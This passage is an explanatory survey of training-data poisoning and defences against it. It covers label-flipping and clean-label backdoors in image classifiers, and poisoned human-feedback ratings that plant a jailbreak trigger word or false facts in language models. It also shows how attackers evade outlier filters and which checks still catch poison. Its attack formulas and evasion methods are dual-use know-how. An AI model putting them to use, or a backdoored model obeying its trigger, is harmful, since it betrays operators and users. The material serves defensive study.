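Finding r exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large datasets, and the researchers compute lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve each one exactly and add up the answers. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier, and count the original labels it disagrees with.

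In the paper's most striking case, the attacker gets the classifier to read a handwritten 0 as a 4 by changing the labels of just two training images, both zeros. The paper describes this as two labels out of thousands, although the training set it lists for this pair of digits has 1,404 images.

But the result shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training may settle on another one. The researchers therefore changed the labels they had found, retrained, and recorded how often the target got the wanted label:

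| Dataset | Training examples | Labels changed, on average | Share of labels | Target got the wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25% | 99% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 4,256 | 24% | 100% |

For the digits, the method calculated that very few labels needed changing, but those changes usually failed when tried. For film reviews and tweets, its counts overstate how many labels an attacker must change, because a linear classifier gets many of these texts wrong even without an attacker, and the method counts every such error as a label to change. An older method that uses knowledge of how the victim trains its model changed only 67 labels on average for the film reviews, and the target got the wanted label 61% of the time.

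### Backdoors made from labels alone

Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the examples, even though a model would seem to need to see the trigger during training to learn it. Their attack, FLIP, plants a backdoor in an image classifier when no training image contains the trigger.

The attacker first makes a private copy of the training set, adds the trigger to some images, gives them the wrong label and trains a model on the result. This produces an ordinary backdoored model, and the attacker records its weights at many points during training. The next step is to find labels for the *unaltered* images that would push a model in the same direction. Let θ_k be the recorded weights at some point, θ_{k+1} the weights after one more training step on the backdoored images, and φ_{k+1} the weights after one step from the same starting point on clean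 images with adjustable labels. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖².

If this ratio is zero, the relabelled clean images had the same effect on the model as images with the trigger. The denominator keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose mixtures lean most strongly towards a wrong class and changes their labels to that class.

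On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, flipping 1,000 labels (2%) made the model classify 99.4% of trucks as deer when they carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern across the image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack worked 87% of the time with 500 flips, 55% with 300 and 12% with 150. Relabelling random trucks as deer instead needed about ten times as many flips.

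Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips and the wave pattern and got 99.7%, close to the original figure. But when the trigger was a small high-contrast patch, they got 32%, compared with the 99.9% Jha and colleagues had reported. Jha and colleagues themselves reached only 30% with a trigger of three altered pixels. An attacker who controls only labels therefore can't rely on every trigger to work.

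Knowing the training images mattered more to the attacker than knowing the model. Labels designed for one network worked 98% of the time on a different but related one, and 40% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large, quite different model. A real crowd worker would be worse off than the attacker in the experiment, because FLIP selects the best images to relabel from the entire training set. A worker who labels a tenth of the images would, on average, be given only 100 of the best 1,000, and would have to relabel less useful images to reach the same total.

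Labels that come from another model are also open to this attack. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Many researchers regarded this as a defence against backdoors, because the student trains only on clean images. Jha and colleagues confirmed this for an ordinary backdoor, which worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher but 0.2% of the time in the student. But when they used a version of FLIP to design the teacher's answers, the backdoor did pass to the student. An attacker who controls the teacher has more options than a crowd worker, because a teacher can give mixed labels, such as 60% truck and 40% deer.

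### Clean-label poisoning by feature collision

An attacker who controls examples but not labels has to find examples that do harm even when they are labeled correctly. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this that many later attacks build on.

It works best against a common shortcut called transfer learning. To build an image classifier, a developer downloads a network already trained on a large public dataset. This network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the picture shows. The developer leaves the network as it is and trains only a new last layer, which draws a boundary between the classes in the space of features.

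Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and alters it slightly to make the poison p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

- t is the target, the photograph of the fish. The attacker never alters it.
- b is the base, the original photograph of the dog.
- x is the picture that the attacker is adjusting, and "argmin" means the version of x that makes the whole expression as small as possible.
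- f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish, so making it small gives the picture the same features as the fish.
- The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the dog. Making it small keeps the picture looking like a dog to a person.
- β sets the balance. If it is too low, the labeller may notice that something is wrong, and if it is too high, the features stay too far from the fish's.

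To solve this, the attacker starts with the dog image and alternates between adjusting it slightly to bring its features closer to the fish's and moving its pixels slightly back towards the original. This works because a network's features can change a lot when the pixels change very little.

The labeller sees a dog and labels the image "dog". During training, the last layer has to put this poisoned image on the dog side of the boundary. The fish is at almost the same point in feature space, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

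The researchers ran the attack 1,099 times on a classifier of dogs and fish, with a different target each time. It succeeded every time with a single poisoned picture among about 1,800 training images, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the perfect success rate partly to the set-up, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than there were training images, and so could always fit the poison.

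The same trick fails when the developer retrains the whole network. In a test with an aeroplane as the target and a frog as the base, the early layers adjusted during training until the poison's features looked like a frog's again, without moving the aeroplane's features towards the frog's. The researchers got around this by using 50 poisons, each made from a different picture overlaid with the target at up to 30% opacity. This made the model classify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the goal was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the ones the model was least sure about.

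### What it costs to lack label access

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarizes the literature as showing that clean-label backdoors need a higher poison rate than attacks that also change labels, and succeed less often. Results on CIFAR-10 show roughly how large the difference is. The first three rows come from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and the last from Jha and colleagues.

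| What the attacker controls | Poisoned examples out of 50,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 75 | The backdoor works very reliably |
| Images only, with the trigger simply added | 1,250 | Success above 50% for only one of the ten classes |
| Images only, with each image also made harder to recognise | 75 | Success above 50% for half of the classes |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 99.4% success on trucks |

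The rows don't all use the same trigger, so the comparison between images alone and labels alone is loose. But the first two rows do share a trigger, and their results differ greatly. A model can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its beak and wings, so it does not need to use a pattern in the corner, but if the label is wrong, only the pattern predicts it.

Turner and colleagues closed much of the gap by making the poisoned birds slightly harder to recognise as birds, so that the model relied on the pattern instead. However, the attacker needs a separately trained network to compute these changes. Random cropping and mirroring, which developers commonly apply to training images, also made the pattern useless until the researchers repeated it in all four corners. When they also made the pattern faint enough to escape notice, the attack needed at least 300 images.

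Clean-label attackers usually need to know more, too. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, notes that earlier attacks of this kind had worked only when the attacker knew the victim's model completely. Feature collision, for instance, requires the attacker to know the function f, which is realistic when the developer uses a well-known public network but not when the network is private.

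An attacker with partial knowledge may not realise that the attack will fail. With 60% of the Android malware detector's features, Suciu and colleagues' attack worked 77% of the time on the substitute model but only 12% of the time on the real one.

More recent methods need less knowledge of the training data. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) consider someone who supplies photographs of their own face to a face-recognition system and has no access to anyone else's. Their attack uses only examples from the target class and public images of a similar kind. Earlier attackers picked a trigger and then tried to make the model associate it with the target class. Zeng and colleagues compute a trigger that already resembles the features of that class, so the model learns the association easily. When they poisoned 0.05% of the training images in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs,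 the model assigned 85.8% of test images with the trigger to the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks achieved 1.7% at the same poison rate, even with knowledge of the whole training set.

Reliability is the remaining problem. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran several attacks under the same conditions. Feature collision worked 92% of the time in a set-up close to the original. The rate fell to 51% when the victim cropped and mirrored its training images, and to 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. It would be hard to use such an attack to make a camera misjudge a real object, which never looks exactly the same twice.

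The team then set up a standard test of transfer learning with 25 poisoned images out of 2,500 and a strict limit on how much each image could change. Feature collision worked 22% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 7% when the attacker didn't. A newer attack called Bullseye Polytope worked 85% of the time on a known network but 8.5% on an unknown one. Training the whole network from scratch reduced both to under 3%. The limit on changes mattered because some supposedly clean poisons from the original papers were badly distorted, including a cat so unrecognisable that a human labeller might well have thrown it out.

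Attacks have improved since 2020. The clean-label attack that Xu and colleagues tested averaged 79%, although it relied on knowing the victim's training data and model design.

### Training without labellers

All of these difficulties arise only when someone independent of the attacker looks at an example and chooses its label, but many modern models learn from unlabelled data.

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so each word serves as the label for the words before it. Whoever writes a web page therefore also writes its labels. For example, no annotator had to approve the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. In this kind of training, there is little distinction between clean-label and other poisoning.

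Models that learn from captioned pictures are similar, since the owner of a website usually supplies both the picture and the caption. The buyer of an expired domain is an exception, because they control only the pictures.

Other image models use no text. In one common form of self-supervised learning, the developer cuts two pieces from the same picture and trains the model to give them similar features. If an attacker puts the same small patch on many pictures of dogs, the model can learn to associate the patch with dogs. If a company later adds a classifier on top of the model, the classifier may inherit that association even though the company carefully checked its own labels.

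Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those predictions. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this process by adding unlabelled examples. To get a particular photograph of a cat classified as a dog, the attacker adds a series of blended pictures that change gradually from a correctly labelled dog to the cat. The model labels the first blend a dog with high confidence, trains on that label, and then does the same with each successive blend until it labels the cat a dog. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough. More accurate training methods were also more vulnerable, so developers can't expect the problem to go away as these methods improve.

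### User ratings as labels

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer often trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula connects the scores r(A) and r(B) to the raters' choices:

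P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose ten people compare a refusal with a harmful answer, and nine prefer the refusal. A reward model's best-fitting scores for the two answers then differ by ln(9/1), about 2.2, in favour of the refusal. If an attacker adds ten votes for the harmful answer, the count becomes 9 to 11 and the difference becomes ln(9/11), about −0.2, so the harmful answer now scores slightly higher. The attacker has to outvote the honest raters to do this on ordinary questions, but not on questions that contain an odd trigger phrase, because honest raters won't have voted on any of those.

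*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack by a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them, and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to obey any harmful request containing that word. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to make the reward model much worse at recognising harmful answers when the word was present. For the language model to learn the behaviour, about 5% of the ratings had to be poisoned, because training it with the reward model weakened the attack. One rater among hundreds could hardly supply that many, but a contractor with a large share of the work could.

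Products that collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the public give many more people some control over labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that a single user can carry out. The user can't write the model's answers, but can ask the model to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then give the false statement a thumbs-up whenever it appears. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood when people asked ordinary questions. The researchers used this attack to plant invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news. It works only if the operator trains on public ratings without screening them first, so an operator that uses the ratings only to measure satisfaction isn't exposed to it.

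### When restricting label access helps

Restricting who can set labels is most useful when the labeller judges each example independently and the attacker doesn't know the model. The factory that has its own inspectors grade welds is in this position. A contractor who tampers with its cameras can no longer mark a bad weld as good, so he can't use the attack that needed only 75 examples in Turner and colleagues' experiment. The attacks still open to him take more skill, and they become unreliable if the factory keeps its model private.

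Controlling the labels protects the factory much less if it uses a public network and trains only the last layer. The attacker then knows exactly how the other layers process a picture (the function f), and one correctly labelled picture may be enough for an attack. Labels from antivirus engines also give little protection, because the attacker can keep submitting files until one gets the desired label.

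An organisation that has to use outside annotators can limit how many labels each of them controls. Suppose accomplices make up a tenth of the workforce and the organisation assigns images at random. If one person labels each image, the accomplices decide a tenth of the labels, or 5,000 out of 50,000. If three people label each image and the majority wins, the accomplices decide a label only when they are at least two of the three. That happens for 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of the images, which is about 1,400 labels. FLIP needed only 1,000, but could choose them from the whole dataset, so the accomplices would probably do considerably worse. If accomplices made up 30% of the workforce, though, they would still decide about 22% of the labels, so majority voting would offer little protection.

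A developer who trains a model on raw web text has no label access to restrict at that stage. They can still protect the later stages, where people write example answers or rate the model's answers, by choosing those people carefully and limiting how much each one contributes. These precautions wouldn't stop a backdoor planted through the web text, although the later training may happen to weaken it.

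## Validation of training data: what each kind of check stops

Most operators check new data before training on it, and reject or repair whatever fails. Because no check can detect poison directly, each one tests for a property that poisoned examples often have, such as an unknown origin or an unusual position among the other examples. An attacker who can make poison without that property gets past the check.

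| What the check examines | What the operator compares | What it rejects | Poison that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and simple statistics | Each example with fixed rules on type, length, range and repetition | Malformed, extreme or repeated examples | Anything well formed |
| Origin and integrity | Each file with a recorded hash or signature, or each source with rules on who may contribute | Altered files, untrusted sources | Poison that was there before the hash, or that comes through a trusted source |
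| Position among other data | Each example with the rest of its class | Outliers | Poison that stays close to clean data or forms its own cluster |
| Effect on accuracy | Two models, trained with and without the example | Examples that cause more errors | Targeted and backdoor poison |
| Traces inside a trained model | The features of all examples in a class | Examples that share an unusual feature | Many clean-label backdoors |

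### Format and simple statistics

A format check needs only the example and a list of rules. An email must have a valid sender, a temperature reading must lie within the sensor's range, and a web page must be long enough and in the right language. Developers wrote most of these rules to remove junk, so the rules stop poison only when it looks like junk. Almost all of Poison Fountain's faulty code, for example, passed the code filters that Zhang and colleagues tried.

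Range limits restrict an attacker. Several older attacks on models that predict numbers used poisoned data with the most extreme values allowed, which made the data easy to spot. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from submitting one harmful example a thousand times, but not from submitting a thousand slight variations of it.

### Origin and integrity

A hash check rejects any file that has changed since someone recorded its fingerprint. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. In the weld factory, each camera could sign its pictures so that nobody could swap them undetected on the way to the training set. But the contractor who services the cameras could put a mark in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting picture. Similarly, a hash of a web page doesn't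 protect against the person who wrote the page.

Operators who train systems on data from the public usually have no signatures to check, but they can check how many sources the data comes from and over what period. *WAPP* (2026) tests this approach on web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website. The firewall learns from live traffic what people normally type into each field, then blocks everything else. An attacker can therefore train it to accept malicious requests by sending them during the learning period.

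Without any filtering, a few malicious requests in the training data were enough to make the firewall let attacks through. The researchers trained it on 990 genuine requests to the username field of a practice website and then tried ten attacks, all of which it blocked. When malicious requests made up 0.2% of the training data, or about two requests, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% all of them. The experiment assumed that these malicious requests had already got past an older firewall that looks for known attacks, because requests that the older firewall blocks never reach the training data.

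The researchers then added seven signals of trust. The system drops requests that the older firewall flagged, learns only from requests that the website answered successfully, and ignores activity that lasts less than 12 hours. It can also cap the number of requests it counts from one address. It writes a rule for a page only after collecting at least 50 requests, from at least 50 addresses. It allows a special character, such as an apostrophe, in a field only if at least 90% of the field's values contain it.

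In a second experiment, the system learned from 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, and the researchers tested the resulting rules on 66 separate attack requests. Without filtering, the system learned 11 rules, eight of which accepted at least one attack, and 35% of the attack requests got through. With filtering by all seven signals, 11% of the rules accepted an attack and 9% of the attack requests got through. A resilience score that combines these two measures rose from 53% to 90%.

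The 90% rule contributed more than the signals about origin, and it was the only check whose removal lowered the score. It works without removing poisoned requests: 40 of the 116 were still in the data, but the characters the attacker needed were too rare for the rules to allow. An attacker who spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours met the conditions on sources and timing, but failed because the desired character appeared in at most half of the values. If honest users never type a character, an attacker must send nine times as many requests as they do to reach 90%, which is hard on a busy page but may be easy on one that few people visit.

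### Outliers

An outlier check compares each example with the others. In the earlier spam filter that counts links, the legitimate training emails have 1, 2 and 3 links and the spam emails have 7, 8 and 9, which puts the boundary at 5. This time the attacker can add emails labelled as legitimate and wants an email with 6 links to get through. Adding one email with 20 links is enough, because it raises the legitimate average to 6.5 and the boundary to 7.25.

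Suppose the operator rejects any email labelled legitimate whose number of links differs by more than 3 from the average of the genuine ones. The email with 20 links fails this check, but emails with 5 links pass. Seven of those raise the average to 4.1 and the boundary to 6.05, so the attack still works but needs seven emails instead of one.

The check can also help the attacker. If the operator recomputes the average after the seven emails are added, the genuine email with 1 link is 3.1 links from the new average. The operator discards that email, and the boundary moves further in the attacker's favour, to about 6.2.

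Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that attackers could do this to real classifiers. They tested five filters, which scored each example by:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- its error under a model trained on all the data
- how far it departs from the main patterns of variation in the data
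- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each of the five filters discarded the 5% of each class that looked most anomalous. The filters defeated every earlier attack the researchers tried, because none of those attacks had taken the filters into account. The new attacks added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. On a set of Enron emails, about 124 poisoned messages raised a linear spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, about 750 poisoned reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 29%. The attacks did this much damage whichever filter the operator used.

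They worked because a filter's rule also tells the attacker where poison is safe. If F is the set of examples that the filter accepts, the attacker solves

maximise the error of the model trained on C ∪ P, with P inside F and |P| = 0.03 × |C|,

where C is the clean data and P the poison. When the attacker adds only 3%, the centres of the classes hardly move. The attacker can therefore work out F from the clean data in advance and choose the most harmful examples inside it.

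An attacker can defeat some of the filters, those that depend more on individual examples, by placing several poisoned examples close together. Each then has near neighbours, so the fifth filter treats it as normal. The model also tends to fit a cluster more closely than a lone example, so the clustered examples have small errors. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned examples, one per class, each repeated many times. The attacker can add a little noise to the copies to get past a check for duplicates.

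Solving this problem directly is slow because every change to the poison changes the trained model. The researchers instead chose a bad model first, then looked for poison that would make training produce it. Poison that fits the bad model has a small error under it, so it passes the third filter. On the Enron emails, this method reached a 17% error rate in 27 seconds, compared with almost five hours for the direct search.

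The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Without the test data, the best attack on the Enron emails caused an error rate of 19% instead of 24%. The third filter was also harder to evade when the operator used a training algorithm the attacker didn't expect. The attacks were weaker on two simpler image tasks, where the classes are further apart.

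More recent work suggests that an attacker may not need to know the filter at all. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied regression models, which predict a number such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poison to maximise

α × (damage to the model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

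The risk term is lowest for points whose distance from the correct prediction is about that of a typical genuine point. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth.

The researchers tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, against three defences. TRIM repeatedly retrains the model on the examples with the smallest errors. Huber regression gives less weight to large errors, and SEVER removes examples that have an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences made the predictions worse than having no defence. Even against attacks that weren't designed to be stealthy, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

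TRIM fails for the same reason as the check that threw out the genuine email with 1 link. Stealthy poison has small errors, so TRIM keeps it and discards noisy genuine points. However, stealthy attacks do less damage to an undefended model, so a defence that performs worse than no defence against them may still be worthwhile if cruder attacks are more likely.

The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects points that fall outside the expected range. Unlike TRIM, it does not require the user to specify how much of the data is poisoned. Its advantage appears mainly when more than 20% or 30% of the data is poisoned. Few outsiders could supply that much, but someone who found a flaw in one type of industrial sensor might control every sensor of that type.

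### Effect on accuracy

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests how a candidate training example affects a model, rather than what the example looks like. The operator trains one model on a small trusted set and another on the same set plus the candidate, then compares the two on a quiz set of correctly labelled examples. If adding the candidate causes substantially more mistakes, the operator rejects it.

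This check caught the emails used in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which the same researchers devised. A single one makes so many ordinary words look like spam that the filter's score on the test messages drops noticeably. But the check missed the junk messages meant to hide a rival's bid, because they affect one future email that isn't among the test messages. It would also miss a backdoor, because no test message contains the trigger.

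RONI also tests examples one at a time, while many attacks rely on the combined effect of hundreds. With a test set of 500 messages, accuracy can't change by less than one message, or 0.2 percentage points, and one poisoned example among thousands will rarely change it even that much. The trusted set therefore has to be small enough for a single example to matter. Each candidate also needs its own training run, which is usually impractical for large models. At one minute per run, testing 50,000 candidates one after another would take about five weeks.

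### Traces inside the model

When a model learns a backdoor, the trigger leaves a trace in the features that the model computes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this trace to find poisoned examples:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every example in a class, record the features h from one of the model's late layers, and compute their average, h̄.
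3. Find the direction v in which the features of that class vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((h − h̄) · v)², which is high if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch.

Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. Only the pixel explains the label, so the model learns to represent it strongly. In that representation, the main difference between examples in the "bird" class is whether they have the pixel. Looking for the main difference in the raw images fails to reveal the altered pictures, because a single pixel is a tiny part of the variation between images.

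The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Before the check, the backdoors worked between 74% and almost 100% of the time. In most runs the check left ten or fewer poisoned images, and after retraining the backdoor worked about as often as the trigger fools a clean model by chance. In the worst run 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. A check can therefore be useful even if it misses more than a fifth of the poisoned images, as long as too few remain for the attack to work.

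The operator has to guess how many poisoned images there might be, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class because the operator doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a guess of 500, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total, at least 7,000 of them clean. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss would matter more in a small dataset.

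Small amounts of poison are also harder to find. The paper proves that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if

(distance between the average features of the two groups)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. The scores may work below that distance, but without the guarantee.

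Operators still use the spectral method, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a backdoor defence for federated learning, includes a version of it. But the method was designed to catch poisoned data with wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures labelled "bird" really are birds, so they differ less from the rest of the class. In *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a refinement of the spectral method, against four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SPECTRE reduced the success rate of Narcissus, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, from 91% to 12%. The other three attacks still succeeded 56%, 76% and 90% of the time.

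### Starting from a few known poisons

An operator who has already found some of the poison can use it to look for the rest. In the main experiment by Han and colleagues, the operator starts with 22 images from the training set whose status an expert has established: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate set of photographs, which the attacker hasn't touched, computes features for all the images. The method then gives each remaining image i a score:

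score(i) = Σ w(i, j) × g(j) / Σ w(i, j).

Both sums run over the 22 verified images. For each verified image j, g(j) is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w(i, j) grows exponentially with the similarity between the features of images i and j. The operator removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The verified images include ten times as many clean ones as poisoned ones, so an image is removed only if the poisoned ones get, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

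The team tested three targeted clean-label attacks at several strengths, always with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. In every case, the method found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and reduced the attack's success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean.

Other filters did much worse at finding poison. Deep k-NN removes images whose label disagrees with most of their nearest neighbours, EPIC drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of others, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. These are the results for one attack, gradient matching, at medium strength:

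| Method | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The success rates in this table are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also dropped by almost five percentage points, although the filter removed less than 0.5% of the data. The defended and undefended models may have differed in something other than the filtering. The counts of poisoned images found are better evidence that SAGE works.

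On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SAGE found only half of the poisoned data, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE was the best compromise against the four clean-label backdoors, though Narcissus still succeeded 13% of the time and the others 27% to 46%. Another method cut all four success rates to about 10% or less, but reduced the model's accuracy to around 50%.

The main limitation is that the operator must already have two poisoned examples from the same attack. That is realistic after an incident, when investigators have worked out what happened, but not for routine checks on new data. The method also assumes that poisoned examples resemble one another. An attacker could make them more varied, which would weaken the attack somewhat, but the researchers haven't tested how well that would work.

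### Voting by models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the harm from poisoned data without trying to detect it. The operator divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every input. The operator assigns each example to a part by hashing it, so adding or removing one example never moves another. One added example can therefore change only one model, and so at most one vote on any input.

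Suppose there are 250 models, and 160 of them say an email is spam while 90 say it is legitimate. In the worst case, every poisoned example lands in a different part and turns one "spam" vote into a "legitimate" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 34 poisoned examples the vote is 126 to 124, and the answer is still "spam". After 35 it is 125 to 125. Whether the answer changes then depends on the rule for ties, which always favours the class that comes first in the list. The guarantee is therefore 35 if "spam" comes first and 34 if "legitimate" does. In general, it is

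⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the operator uses whichever rival gives the smallest result. An attacker who alters an existing example, instead of adding one, may affect two models, because the altered version can land in a different part. Each altered example therefore counts twice, and the guarantee covers only 17 of them.

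This holds for any poisoning attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also holds for backdoors, provided the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

But each model sees only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Models | Images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images tolerated for half of the test images | Total training time on one graphics processor |
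|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, as most answers are wrong | 300 minutes |

In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached about 93% accuracy. Few operators would give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy for protection against nine poisoned images. Most votes in this test were also much closer than 160 to 90. With 250 models, the typical guarantee of five poisoned images corresponds to a lead of only about ten votes. Training is practical because the models are small and can train in parallel, but the operator has to run all of them for every prediction.

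Voting among many models works much better when each model can learn from few examples. For handwritten digits, 1,200 models with 50 images each reached 95.9% accuracy, and half of the test images were safe from 448 poisoned training images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence can protect a training set of N examples from more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting is close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to train models that need less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger guarantees by using each example to train several models.

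An operator who trusts the examples but not the labels can do better with a second version of the method, in which every model learns general features from all the unlabelled images and uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, and half of the test images were safe from 392 flipped labels. For comparison, Jha and colleagues' backdoor worked 55% of the time with 300 flips against an ordinary model. The second version suits a company that takes its own photographs and hires strangers to label them, but it offers no guarantee if an attacker can also alter the photographs.

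### False rejections and trusted data

Strict checks also reject good data or lead to models that reject good inputs. With its standard settings, the filter in *WAPP* kept out every test attack even when 10% of the training traffic was malicious. But the resulting rules blocked all 15 genuine comments in one test and 12 of 15 genuine usernames in another. One rule blocked the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because of its comma and exclamation mark.

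The operator can relax the threshold. When a special character had to appear in only 10% of values instead of 90%, the firewall accepted all 43 genuine usernames in a further test and still blocked all 13 real attacks. But the lower threshold also makes poisoning easier. To get an otherwise unused character accepted, an attacker now needs one request for every nine honest ones, instead of nine for every honest one.

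When poison is rare, most of the examples that even an accurate check rejects are clean. Suppose 50 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a check catches 95% of the poison while wrongly flagging 1% of clean examples. It flags about 48 poisoned examples and 500 clean ones. An operator who discards them all loses only 1% of the clean data, but if staff review each one, they examine about ten clean examples for every poisoned one.

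Many checks also need data that the operator already trusts. RONI needs a quiz set, and outlier filters work best if the operator sets their thresholds on clean data. Other defences that Han and colleagues surveyed need between 100 and 10,000 verified clean examples. Human inspection isn't enough to verify the data. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than guessing.

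Trusted data therefore has to come from a source the operator trusts. The weld factory can have its own staff photograph a few hundred welds under supervision, but a company that trains on public web pages has no equivalent for most of its data. If an operator keeps adding accepted examples to its reference set, an attacker may also be able to gradually shift what counts as normal with each retraining.

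A description such as "extensive validation" is too vague to judge how feasible an attack is. An image service could check formats, verify hashes and remove outliers, and still accept a clean-label poisoned picture uploaded from an ordinary account. Another service might only compare uploads with the features of known poison, and catch that picture but miss a new kind of attack. An assessor needs to know which checks the operator runs and whether anyone has tested them with poison designed to pass them.

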